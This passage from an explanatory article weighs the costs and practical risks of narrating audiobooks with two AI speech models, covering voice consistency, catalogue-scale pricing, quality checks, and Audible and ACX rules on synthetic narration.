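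The other risk is that listeners hear the change of model. The same saved voice may sound slightly different on Flash and Flash-Lite, so each voice should stay on one model for the whole book. That is simple when the narrator isn't a character. In a first-person novel, the narrator also speaks in the dialogue, and the program should send those lines to Flash-Lite along with the narration. The two models might also differ in loudness or background sound. An audio engineer can even out the loudness, but a hiss that comes and goes with every line of dialogue is harder to hide.

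Mixing the models only makes sense if Flash performs the dialogue better than Flash-Lite, and listening tests provide little evidence of that in English. Compared with using Flash-Lite for everything, the mixed version costs 54 cents more this year and $1.08 more from January, which is cheap if the acting improves. The publisher can find out by generating both versions of one chapter that has a lot of dialogue.

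### A catalogue of 10,000 books

For 10,000 such books, or 100,000 hours of speech, the standard price until 31 December is $81,000 with Flash, $59,400 with both models and $54,000 with Flash-Lite. In January these prices double to $162,000, $118,800 and $108,000. Compared with Flash alone, using both models saves $21,600 this year or $43,200 next year. The savings are half as large in batch.

The saving per book is still $2.16 this year, so it disappears if the mixed version takes an editor four more minutes per book. A large catalogue helps only by spreading the cost of writing and testing the program over more books.

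Checking the recordings can easily cost more than this year's saving. Paying someone $30 an hour to listen to five minutes of every book costs $25,000. The publisher could instead transcribe the recordings with Gemini 3.5 Transcribe and compare the text with the script. Transcription costs about half a cent a minute, which is $3 a book or $30,000 for the catalogue. This would catch missing and wrong words, but not drift or bad acting.

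Choosing one model for each book is simpler. If the publisher makes 2,000 novels on Flash and the other 8,000 books on Flash-Lite, the total is again $59,400, because 20% of the hours are still on Flash. The novels also get Flash for the narration as well as the dialogue.

The publisher would also have to work fast to get this year's price. Generating 100,000 hours of speech in December means producing about 134 hours of audio every hour, day and night. Google limits how much each customer can generate at once, so the publisher should check its limits before counting on the lower price.

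### What audiobook sellers accept

Audible, Amazon's audiobook store, restricts synthetic narration. Many authors and publishers submit books to it through a service called ACX, which requires a human narrator "unless otherwise authorized". ACX also tells rights holders not to pay a producer they suspect of using unauthorised text-to-speech. A book narrated with Flash or Flash-Lite therefore can't go through an ordinary ACX submission.

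In an older version of its requirements, ACX banned text-to-speech outright, saying that Audible's listeners choose audiobooks for the performance as well as the story. ACX now says Audible is working to accept text-to-speech from other companies, but gives no date.

Audible sells books with synthetic narrators when Amazon supplies the voice. Publishers Weekly's *Audible expands catalog with AI narration and translation services* (2025) reports that Audible offered publishers more than 100 AI voices in English, Spanish, French and Italian. Independent authors could use a similar number of voices through an invitation-only test with KDP, Amazon's self-publishing service. Audible labels these computer-read titles "Narrator: Virtual Voice", according to Narration Box, a company that sells AI narration.

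Narration Box names Spotify for Authors, Google Play Books and Kobo Writing Life as services that accept AI-narrated audiobooks. The company has an interest in making AI narration look easy to sell, so publishers should check each store's current terms, including any rules on labelling. A publisher that relies on Audible should ask for authorisation before generating any audio. Otherwise, if it rushes to finish its catalogue in December for the lower price, it may have thousands of files that Audible won't accept.
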